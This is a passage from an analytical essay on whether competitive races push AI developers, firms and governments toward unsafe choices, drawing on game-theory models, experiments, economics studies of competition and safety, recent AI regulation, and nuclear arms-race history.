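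A pause also has to begin early enough. Once the technology is ahead of safety research, firms that pause lose growth while they wait for the research to catch up, and the systems they have already built remain dangerous in the meantime. If the risk of disaster is 8 percent a year and the firms discount future profits by 15 percent a year, the paper's formulas imply that they will pause only if safety research can catch up within about 2.3 years, and will otherwise race until disaster strikes.

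The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what a pause achieves. Tan assumes the race is already under way and the rival will deploy if its opponent does not. Under those assumptions, holding back does not change the chance of disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a rival can see a pause and respond with its own, so holding back can lower the risk.

| | Tan | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
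|---|---|---|
| **The choice** | Deploy first or come second | Any speed, changeable at any time |
| **The rival's response to restraint** | It deploys | It may slow down too |
| **The source of the danger** | Whichever side deploys | The leader's distance ahead of safety research |
| **The loser's reward** | Little or nothing | Continuing profits |

Tan does not assign a payoff to the case in which nobody deploys. If that case is worth 0, each side prefers it to deploying first at −14, and the suicide region becomes an assurance game. Tan's result therefore describes a race in which trust has already gone, but it does not show that rivals could never build trust. The more hopeful result is limited because the firms count only their lost profits. In the example above, the two firms would race at a risk just under 5 percent a year, which adds up to nearly a 40 percent chance of disaster within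 a decade, so they may pause far too late for everyone else.

### Seeing and trusting the rival

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model by the same two economists, shows how much depends on what rivals can see. In this model, a firm that stops can never start again. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know the other is rational, they always stop by the point where one more step would add more to the risk than to profits, even for a firm whose rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop as well.

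This reasoning fails if news of a stop arrives slowly. A firm that stops alone may be left behind for a long time while its rival keeps adding to the danger, so both may race until disaster is certain. Doubt about the rival's character has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic who never stops. In a setting where both firms would do best to stop at once, they race to disaster if trust is low. If trust is intermediate, they may either stop or race, and if it is high, two rational firms very rarely race forever.

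Better monitoring usually helps, but a modest improvement can backfire at intermediate levels of trust. Each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop, so neither wants to stop first. To avoid this, monitoring has to be fast enough that a firm loses almost nothing by stopping first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes a related problem with secrecy inside companies. A firm that can hide its newest system before releasing it can build a lead before its rival has any reason to respond. The longer it can hide the system, the harder it is to keep a pause in place.

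### When states might choose to stop

Governments may care more about survival than firms do. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either pauses to make its AI fully safe or races with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure the researchers base on surveys of AI experts. Even the most hostile rivals can consider a disaster far worse than losing, whereas in the 2013 model they considered it no worse. Each state also has only two options instead of a sliding scale of precautions. Together, these changes allow outcomes that the earlier model could not produce.

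For example, suppose that two evenly matched states each value a safe victory at 1, a safe defeat at 0 and a catastrophe at −C. A state that pauses while the other races still has a 20 percent chance of winning. If C is below 1.5, each state races regardless of what the other does. If C is between 1.5 and 7.5, each prefers to match the other's choice. Above 7.5, each pauses even if the other races, because it would rather have a small chance of a safe victory than add to the danger.

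Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. They add a fourth, Subversion, in which one state is clearly ahead. The leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance. A moratorium is more feasible when the winner gains a smaller advantage, and when there is some uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

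The argument is weakest where it applies the model to the real world. States act on the catastrophe they expect, and the researchers argue that fear of AI is growing. They cite open letters and opinion polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But public worry is only indirect evidence of what the leaders of the United States and China believe. The model also leaves out cheating, which would matter most in the middle range, where each state pauses only if it is confident that the other has paused.

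### People and language models in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests some of these ideas on people. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5 steps. The players also earned money in every round:

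| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it. But a winner who had played unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who had always played unsafe, and half that for one who had done so half the time.

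The researchers' two main predictions, which they had registered in advance, both failed. Players facing a 90 percent risk chose the unsafe option about as often as players facing 60 percent, and people who liked gambling in a separate test did not play more recklessly. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and their paper describes that group's results inconsistently. According to a caption, the group chose the unsafe option less often than the other two, but the regressions weakly suggest it did so more often.

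The paper's headline findings came from looking through the data afterward. The strongest is that players were more likely to play unsafe after their rival did. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less robust. After both players had played safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern reversed, and those who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe again.

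The design also limits what the experiment can show about shared disaster, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Nobody had to weigh harm to a rival or to the public. The results fit the idea that recklessness spreads from one player to another, but they do not measure how much of it competition causes, because nobody played without a competitor.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with seven language models instead of people and added races with three, four and five companies. They first checked whether the models understood the game, using 41 short questions about its rules, payoffs and current state. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the expected payoff. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for the two moves, could change how they played even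 though the game was the same.

The models shared no common strategy. Two models might choose unsafe equally often yet respond quite differently to a rival's move or to being behind. Adding companies did not steadily raise or lower the amount of unsafe play, and a steady trend would have been hard to interpret because payoffs also fall as races grow. Three companies that all play safe earn 0.33 each per round, but five lose 0.2 each. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested. For now, language models are poor substitutes for people in this kind of experiment, and they are even poorer substitutes for company boards.

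### Where the argument holds and where it fails

Enmity has the most consistent effect. In every model that includes it, more enmity either raises the danger or leaves it unchanged. The effect of how close the rivals are in the race varies more. Two evenly matched rivals are usually under the most pressure, but a bitter rival slightly behind can be more dangerous than an equal, and one with no hope of catching up poses little danger. A leader far enough ahead can take every precaution, provided it knows how far ahead it is.

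People can act only on the risk they perceive. Suppose the two profit-seeking firms face a true risk of 8 percent a year, high enough that both would benefit from a pause. If they believe the risk is 3 percent, they race against their own interests. It takes only one firm underestimating the risk to spoil a pause, because the other must then decide how to respond to a rival that will not slow down. Even sides that believe in the danger may still race if each thinks that it alone is competent to handle it.

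The argument that a race leads careful actors to accept shared disaster fails, even for selfish rivals, when the disaster would be bad enough compared with losing and each side expects the other to hold back if it does. It can also fail when rivals do not trust each other, if the danger comes only from the leader's technology and is large enough that the leader gains by slowing down alone. And it fails if precautions help a competitor win. These models all assume that the precautions slow development, and mathematics cannot show whether that is true of a particular industry.

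## Does competition lower safety standards in firms and in law?

Economists have studied how competition affects scientists, car inspectors, hospitals and banks. None of these groups could destroy humanity, but the studies show whether competition makes people less careful, and by how much.

### Cheating for small prizes

Experiments with different designs have long given conflicting answers to this question. In a well-known study by Falk and Szech, people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to 45 experiments, which were designed by different research teams and run at the same time. Each experiment compared a group that competed with one that did not. In one, participants earned 10 pence for each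 puzzle they reported solving, and the researchers measured dishonesty by how much they exaggerated. Participants in the competing group also got a 70-pence bonus if they reported more than a rival.

Competition made behavior worse by about 0.09 standard deviations on average, less than half of what researchers usually call a small effect. If behavior follows a bell curve, a random competitor would behave worse than a random non-competitor about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition made no difference. Competition had no significant effect among the designs that other teams had rated more highly. Results varied so much between designs that a single one could plausibly have shown anything from moderate harm to a modest benefit. This is a reason for caution about the race experiment with 338 players, which also used a single design.

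Companies may face more pressure than the participants in these experiments did. The stakes were tiny, the rivals were strangers, and in 19 of the 45 designs bad behavior did not help a participant win. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between those 19 designs and the rest, but they had too few designs to rule out a difference.

### Racing to publish

Scientists have more at stake, because most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, which provides an objective measure of quality. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein before work on its structure began to predict how many citations the structure would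 attract. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

Teams were 60 percent more likely to race each other to determine the structure of a promising protein. They finished these structures more than two months sooner, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Structures of important proteins might be worse because those proteins are harder to work on. To check, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures and who published only about a fifth of them in journals. The link between a protein's promise and poor quality was weaker in these groups, as expected if racing is part of the cause. In a separate survey experiment, researchers from several fields worked faster and planned fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive. Other causes may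 explain some of the 0.7 gap, but there is strong evidence that competition contributed to it.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A rushed protein structure can be redone, but there may be no second attempt after a rushed product causes a global disaster.

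### Inspectors who want repeat business

Many governments license private garages to test cars for pollution. Drivers want their cars to pass even if they pollute too much, and a garage that fails a car may lose the driver's repair business. In New York, drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price, so garages could not compete by charging less. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points, from an average of 93 percent. This means that with each extra rival nearby, about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

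The details suggest that garages cheated. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles did not have higher pass rates when more garages were nearby. Competition raised pass rates mainly for cars built before 2001, whose onboard computers were easier to fool. New garages, which had few regular customers, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established garages did.

A change of less than a tenth of a point is small, but most of these garages already had plenty of competition. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect where there had been little. In Chile, the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and about half the areas have only one. The paper compares pass rates before and after a new firm arrived, using more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles. Existing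 firms' overall pass rate rose by nearly 10 points. Their pass rate on the pollution test alone rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, so they rejected about half as many cars for pollution as before.

Most of the damage came with the first rival, and later rivals added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several firms, they found virtually no effect, as in New York. The New York figure therefore measures the effect of adding one competitor to a crowded market, which can be close to zero even if competition has already done a lot of harm. If the same holds elsewhere, reducing five rivals to four would not make firms much more careful.

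In the Chilean researchers' model of two firms, either both report honestly or both cheat. Both should do better by being honest, because they share the same customers either way and cheating puts their licenses at risk. Depending on the payoffs, this is an assurance game or a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and cooperation is possible in both. In practice, the firms began passing more cars at least six months before the new rival opened, apparently to build a reputation for leniency.

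Barahona and colleagues also report that air pollution rose by about 20 percent where a new firm entered, which seems high. They estimate that abolishing the pollution test would raise vehicle emissions outside Santiago by 49 percent, so halving the rejections could raise all fine-particle pollution by 20 percent only if vehicles produced most of it. They found no effect on traffic accidents, perhaps because drivers care about bad brakes for their own safety.

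Their remedy is to let firms bid for the right to be an area's only inspector. The April 2026 draft calls this the only solution, while another version from the same year, *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, says only that it is effective. A monopoly works here because drivers can't go to another inspector, so the inspector gains nothing by being lenient.

### Hospitals in two reforms

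England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried competition between hospitals twice. The first time, in the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts mainly on price, and buyers had little information about the quality of care. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, compared areas with different numbers of hospitals as the government first promoted competition and later discouraged it. More competition was associated with more deaths after heart attacks and with shorter waiting times, which buyers could see much more easily than survival rates.

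In a 2003 version of the study, Propper and colleagues found that the gap in death rates was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. Over the whole period, the additional deaths associated with competition outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology.

The second attempt began in 2006. The government set a price for each treatment, published information about hospitals and let patients choose among them. Carol Propper studied this reform too, with Martin Gaynor and Rodrigo Moreno-Serra, and this time competition appeared to help. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016) reports their main finding that heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least. Spending did not rise detectably. Patients also moved toward hospitals with shorter waits, fewer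 infections and better survival records.

Later work makes the benefit look less certain. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, followed individual patients over a longer period and distinguished between types of heart attack and stroke. They found no significant effect on deaths from either condition. Deaths after hip fractures fell by 0.62 percentage points, from an average of 3.5 percent, but the margin of error ranged from almost zero to 1.22 points.

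All of these are emergencies, in which patients do not choose their hospital, but researchers use emergency survival as a sign of how well a hospital is run. Patients could choose their hospital for planned operations. *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) found that public hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer. The likely reason is that the fixed prices left these hospitals with larger losses on the operations, so they had little reason to attract more patients.

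### Do rivals make banks reckless?

Economists have not settled whether competition makes banks take more risk or less. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tried to explain why American banks ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s, after decades of relative calm. Keeley argued that when few banks may operate in an area, a banking license is worth a lot, so its owner has good reason to avoid bankruptcy. Competition makes the license less valuable, so the owner has less to lose. Depositors do not restrain the bank's risk-taking, because the government insures their money, and at the time it charged every bank the same rate for that insurance, however risky the bank was. The working-paper version tested this explanation on 85 large banking firms from 1970 to 1986.

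Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the research that followed and called the evidence "mixed". They also showed that, in theory, competition can reduce risk. Suppose a bank with no rivals raises its interest rate on loans from 6 to 12 percent. A shopkeeper who expected to earn 10 percent on the borrowed money can no longer repay it through ordinary trade and may try something riskier. A rival bank would have kept the rate down, so the shopkeeper would have had less reason to take that risk. Both effects could operate at once, and which is larger probably depends on the market.

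### When buyers protect themselves

The results make more sense in light of what buyers knew and who paid for poor quality.

| Setting | Could buyers judge quality? | Who bore the cost of poor quality? | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution tests for cars | Yes, but they wanted leniency | People who breathed the air | More false passes |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Very little | Patients | More heart attack deaths, shorter waits |
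| English hospitals after 2006 | Better than before | Patients | Same or fewer emergency deaths, worse hip and knee replacements |
| Banks with insured deposits | Poorly, and they had little reason to try | Largely the insurer | Disputed |
| Protein structures | Yes, from public scores | Later researchers | Faster but poorer work |

Competition seems to help when buyers can see quality and suffer when it is missing, and to do harm when they cannot see it or someone else suffers. For competition to help, buyers also have to reward quality. In the protein research, scientists rushed even though quality scores were public, because being first earned more credit than being accurate. Sellers also have to make money from the customers whom quality attracts, as the hip and knee replacements show.

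This pattern comes from a few studies that differ in many ways. The two hospital reforms are the closest comparison, but prices and information changed at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

If the pattern is right, frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) should show both effects. Customers quickly notice when a model writes faulty code, and competition pushes developers to fix the problem. But few customers can tell how thoroughly a developer has tested whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, and most victims of such a weapon would not be customers.

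### Governments that compete in laxity

If buyers do not insist on safety, a law can require it, as Marx argued for factory hours. But firms can move, or threaten to. Regulatory competition, in which governments set rules partly to attract or keep such firms, could start a race to the bottom among lawmakers.

Justice Louis Brandeis described such a race, one "not of diligence, but of laxity", in his 1933 dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, a US Supreme Court case about a Florida tax on chain stores. American states had once limited the size and powers of corporations. Then some states began selling looser charters to companies that did most of their business elsewhere. Brandeis wrote that the leading industrial states gave up their own limits because they thought them futile, not because they had stopped believing in them.

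Legal scholars still argue about whether the race did harm. In the 1970s William Cary accused Delaware, which had won it, of leading a race to the bottom at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter replied that investors would pay less for shares in companies whose home state let managers cheat shareholders, so states had a reason to offer good law. His argument assumes that investors see the problem and bear its cost, the same conditions as in the hospital studies. It does not show that competition protects people who own no shares, the group Brandeis was worried about.

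The best statistical evidence of governments undercutting one another concerns taxes. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied 21 wealthy countries from 1982 to 1999. When other countries cut their main corporate tax rate by an average of one percentage point, a typical country cut its own by about two-thirds of a point. This happened only among countries that let capital move freely across their borders, which suggests that governments were responding to the threat that capital would leave rather than just copying a fashionable policy.

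A tax rate is a single public number that directly affects profits. Safety rules are harder to compare and may cost a firm much less, so governments may have less reason to undercut each other on them. David Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested whether American states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste less strictly when the states they competed with for investment did so. He found that states responded to one another's enforcement. In a race to the bottom, states would also respond more to laxer rivals than to stricter ones, relaxing enforcement to match the former and ignoring the latter. Konisky did not find this pattern, so states can evidently follow each other toward stricter enforcement as well as weaker.

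### Strict rules that spread

Competition can also raise standards, which the political scientist David Vogel called the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California had stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and federal law let it keep them and later allowed other states to adopt them. Carmakers needed California's buyers and did not want to build two versions of every car, so they had a reason to meet its limits everywhere. German manufacturers that already met the California standard also had a reason to support stricter rules in Europe, because some of their competitors there would have found those rules harder to meet.

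Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, made a similar argument about the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She set out five conditions under which one government's rules spread abroad without a treaty:

- Its market is too large for companies to abandon.
- Its officials have the expertise and power to enforce the rules.
- It is willing to set strict ones.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, unlike capital.
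- Companies find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate product for each market.

These conditions help explain why taxes and exhaust limits went in opposite directions. A company can escape a tax on its headquarters by moving the headquarters, but if it moves its factory to Texas, the cars it sells in California must still meet California's rules. Regulatory competition is therefore more dangerous when rules apply to where a product is made than when they apply to where it is sold.

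Companies can't easily avoid an AI law that applies to every model offered to Europeans without giving up European customers, but a limit on how they train models could lead them to move the training abroad. Companies can also offer different AI products in different markets more easily than they can with cars. In 2024 Meta said it would release an AI model that handled images as well as text elsewhere but not in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

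### AI law under pressure

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, was supposed to be the next case of the Brussels effect. It bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. South Korea passed a broad AI law in December 2024, which took effect in January 2026.

By then the EU was relaxing its own program. In February 2025 the European Commission, its executive body, dropped a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, saying it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that the EU was retreating from technology rules under American pressure and said it wanted to be more competitive. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the requirements for high-risk AI from August 2026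 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It gave one reason unrelated to competition, which was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. But Virkkunen also argued that rigid rules were holding back European companies, especially small ones.

The proposed delay matters less for catastrophic risk than it may seem, because the duties on general-purpose models had already started to apply on schedule in August 2025. These duties include assessing and reducing severe risks from the most capable models, which come from a few frontier developers, most of them American. The EU was easing other rules, which affected many European businesses.

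American officials were blunter about competition. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he issued a replacement that aimed to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance". The House of Representatives later passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Supporters of the provision warned that differing state rules would help China, but the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

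In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of federal broadband money. In it, he described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and said American companies had to be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation to win it. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the effect depended on the courts, Congress and how far states gave way.

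Some states still passed AI safety laws. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as proof that a state could protect the public while its AI industry kept thriving. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law that December, days after Trump's order, and said it built on California's framework to create a common standard among the leading technology states.

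This looks like Vogel's California effect, but a common standard can also weaken the rules in a stricter state, as well as strengthen them elsewhere. The New York legislature had passed a tougher bill, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final agreement dropped that ban and cut the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million, partly to bring the law closer to California's.

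Officials' own explanations show how directly they connected each change to competition:

| Change | Reasons officials gave | Did they cite competition? |
|---|---|---|
| US revokes Biden's AI order, January 2025 | American dominance in AI, fewer barriers to innovation | Yes |
| EU drops its AI liability proposal, February 2025 | No prospect of agreement, a wish to be more competitive | Partly |
| EU proposes to delay high-risk rules, November 2025 | Missing technical standards, burdens on companies | Partly |
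| US order against state AI laws, December 2025 | A race with adversaries, the cost of differing state rules | Yes |
| California and New York pass frontier AI laws, late 2025 | Public safety, a common standard, continued growth of the industry | Yes, but as compatible with regulation |

These statements show that officials thought the public would accept competition as an argument, but they don't prove that competition caused the changes. A government that dislikes regulation anyway, or wants to please companies that do, will find it convenient to cite a foreign rival. The pressure also differed by level of government. California and New York had little reason to fear that frontier developers would stop selling to their residents, and they tightened their rules. The federal government and the EU were thinking about rivals abroad, and they loosened theirs or tried to.

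## Has rivalry between states produced dangers that no state wanted?

The governments that loosened AI rules in 2025 cited foreign rivals as their reason. Cold War governments gave the same reason for building enough nuclear weapons to destroy one another many times over. The nuclear record is the longest available test of the claim that states drive each other into danger, and many of the once-secret papers are now public.

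### An arms race in two equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began trying to describe the causes of war mathematically. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, traces what later researchers made of the result, which has one equation for each country:

change in A's arms = (A's reaction × B's arms) − (A's restraint × A's arms) + A's grievance

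change in B's arms = (B's reaction × A's arms) − (B's restraint × B's arms) + B's grievance

Reaction is how strongly a country responds to its rival's weapons. Restraint, which Richardson called fatigue, is how much the cost of a country's own weapons slows its buildup. Grievance is hostility that would make a country arm even against an unarmed neighbor.

If two identical countries start with no arms, and each has a restraint of 0.2, a grievance of 1 and a reaction of 0.1, they build quickly at first and then slow down as costs mount. They settle at 10 each, because at that level the rival's arms and the grievance each add 1 a year and cost takes away 2. If their reaction is 0.3 instead, the rival's arms always add more than cost takes away, and the race has no limit.

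| Years since the start | Each side's arms, reaction 0.1 | Each side's arms, reaction 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 17 |
| 20 | 8.6 | 64 |
| 30 | 9.5 | 191 |

In general, a race settles if the product of the two restraint figures is larger than the product of the two reaction figures. Neither country in the runaway case aimed for 191. Making peace may also come too late to help. If both grievances vanished in year 30, each side would still keep adding weapons in reaction to the other's stockpile.

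Smith notes that three countries can be in a runaway arms race even if any two of them alone would settle. In the stable example, adding a third identical country doubles the outside threat each one faces. This cancels out the restraint, so each country's arms grow by 1 a year forever. Real governments also respond late, and *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds that delay to the equations.

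Richardson tested his model on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as it would in a runaway race. But spending can also grow exponentially if generals and arms makers keep winning budget increases at home, whatever the other side does. Smith concludes that later studies offer only limited evidence of stable relationships like Richardson's. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Richardson himself said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Records of particular decisions can show whether leaders did.

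### The Trinity test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans, which would have killed everyone. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts how Robert Oppenheimer took this worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", whereas Bostrom's imagined physicists might have made the opposite choice.

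Further calculations convinced Teller and the others that the reaction could not sustain itself. Carr (2021) writes in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets, hours before the test, on whether it would destroy the world. Stafford and colleagues write that the physicists stayed worried until the test. Teller and two colleagues set out the reasoning in a secret report in 1946. They calculated that, even on assumptions that exaggerated the danger, hot air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as the reactions released it, and that no planned bomb could heat enough air to come near that limit. They still recommended more work on the question.

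The scientists did not knowingly risk the planet to win a race, but rivalry made their ignition calculation less reliable, because wartime secrecy ruled out outside review. Ord adds that they wanted the bomb for their country and so may have been too easily reassured. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which American weapon scientists expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The test showed that the same kind of expert could make a serious mistake, though the ignition calculation had a much wider margin for error.

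Rivalry had a clearer effect on the timing of the test. Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted him to know whether the bomb worked. The bomb's complicated design needed a trial before the military could use it against Japan, but the negotiations determined the date, July 16. Fear of a German bomb cannot explain it, because Germany had surrendered in May 1945. When rain threatened to bring radioactive fallout down on nearby communities in New Mexico, the organizers delayed the test from 4:00 to about 5:30 a.m. but refused to postpone it to another day, accepting the risk of fallout to meet the political deadline.

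The race with Germany had rested on a mistake, since the Germans had given up on a large-scale bomb program in 1942. Ord thinks the fear was reasonable given what the Allied scientists knew. Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944 when he learned there was no German bomb to race against. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, some because they wanted to finish what they had started.

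### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected. Time's *The Atom* reports that Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, responded in October with a memo urging an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. A commission memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* said such a bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

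The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. All eight who attended the meeting opposed an all-out effort. In the report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), six of them wrote that the danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage and that the United States should never build the bomb. They answered the argument that the Soviets might build one first by saying that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviets from building their own, and that America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviets ever used one. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, in a separate statement, called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it, and they thought that monitors outside a country could probably detect its preparations for a test.

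If the committee was right, a country with plenty of atomic bombs lost little by forgoing the hydrogen bomb, even if its rival built one, so this was not a prisoner's dilemma. Truman saw it differently. In January 1950 he met for about seven minutes with his three senior advisers on the question. According to the usual account, he asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice.

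Truman was also under pressure at home. Teller and the physicist Ernest Lawrence were lobbying for the hydrogen bomb, as was Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. Another senator had revealed on television that the government was secretly debating whether to build it. The Communists had just taken power in China, and Truman would have had to defend a decision not to build the bomb to voters who already thought the country was losing ground. These pressures mattered, but most of them were strong because Americans feared the Soviet Union.

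Scientific momentum played a larger part once the hydrogen bomb looked feasible. In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, and Oppenheimer dropped his opposition. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* says he did so largely because he thought a Soviet hydrogen bomb was inevitable. Oppenheimer gave another reason at his 1954 security hearing, which Polenberg (2002) reproduces in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, saying that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it.

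The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. But Soviet work had begun before Truman's decision, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. York and Sakharov could both be right. Restraint probably would not have stopped the Soviets, but waiting might have done the United States little harm. In November 1952, two weeks after its first hydrogen explosion, the United States tested an ordinary atomic bomb more than 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union did not test a comparable hydrogen bomb until 1955.

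### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. A secret report to President Eisenhower the next month warned that the United States was falling behind. Intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

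By late 1961, satellite photographs and other intelligence had shown that the United States was not behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, later put the count at four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones. The Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* uses the episode to argue that a state's mere belief that it is behind can drive a dangerous build-up.

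Richardson's equations show how much such a mistake can enlarge an arms race. Suppose that in the stable example, A believes B has three times as many weapons as it does. A then settles at 50 instead of 10. B sees A's weapons accurately, but it still rises to 30 because A's additional weapons are real. If A believes B has more than four times as many weapons as it does, the race never settles.

Soviet secrecy made the mistake possible, and American politics helped prolong it. The Air Force wanted more missiles and produced the highest estimates of Soviet strength. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed missile gap in 1960, while Eisenhower, who doubted that it existed, was reluctant to reveal the intelligence behind his doubts. The new administration continued the build-up even after evidence showed that the gap did not exist. It deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, partly because the Air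 Force and its allies in Congress had wanted many more. A false belief about a rival started this race, but domestic politics did more to keep it going. The Soviet Union then began a large build-up of its own, and by about 1970 it did have more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

### Seventy thousand warheads

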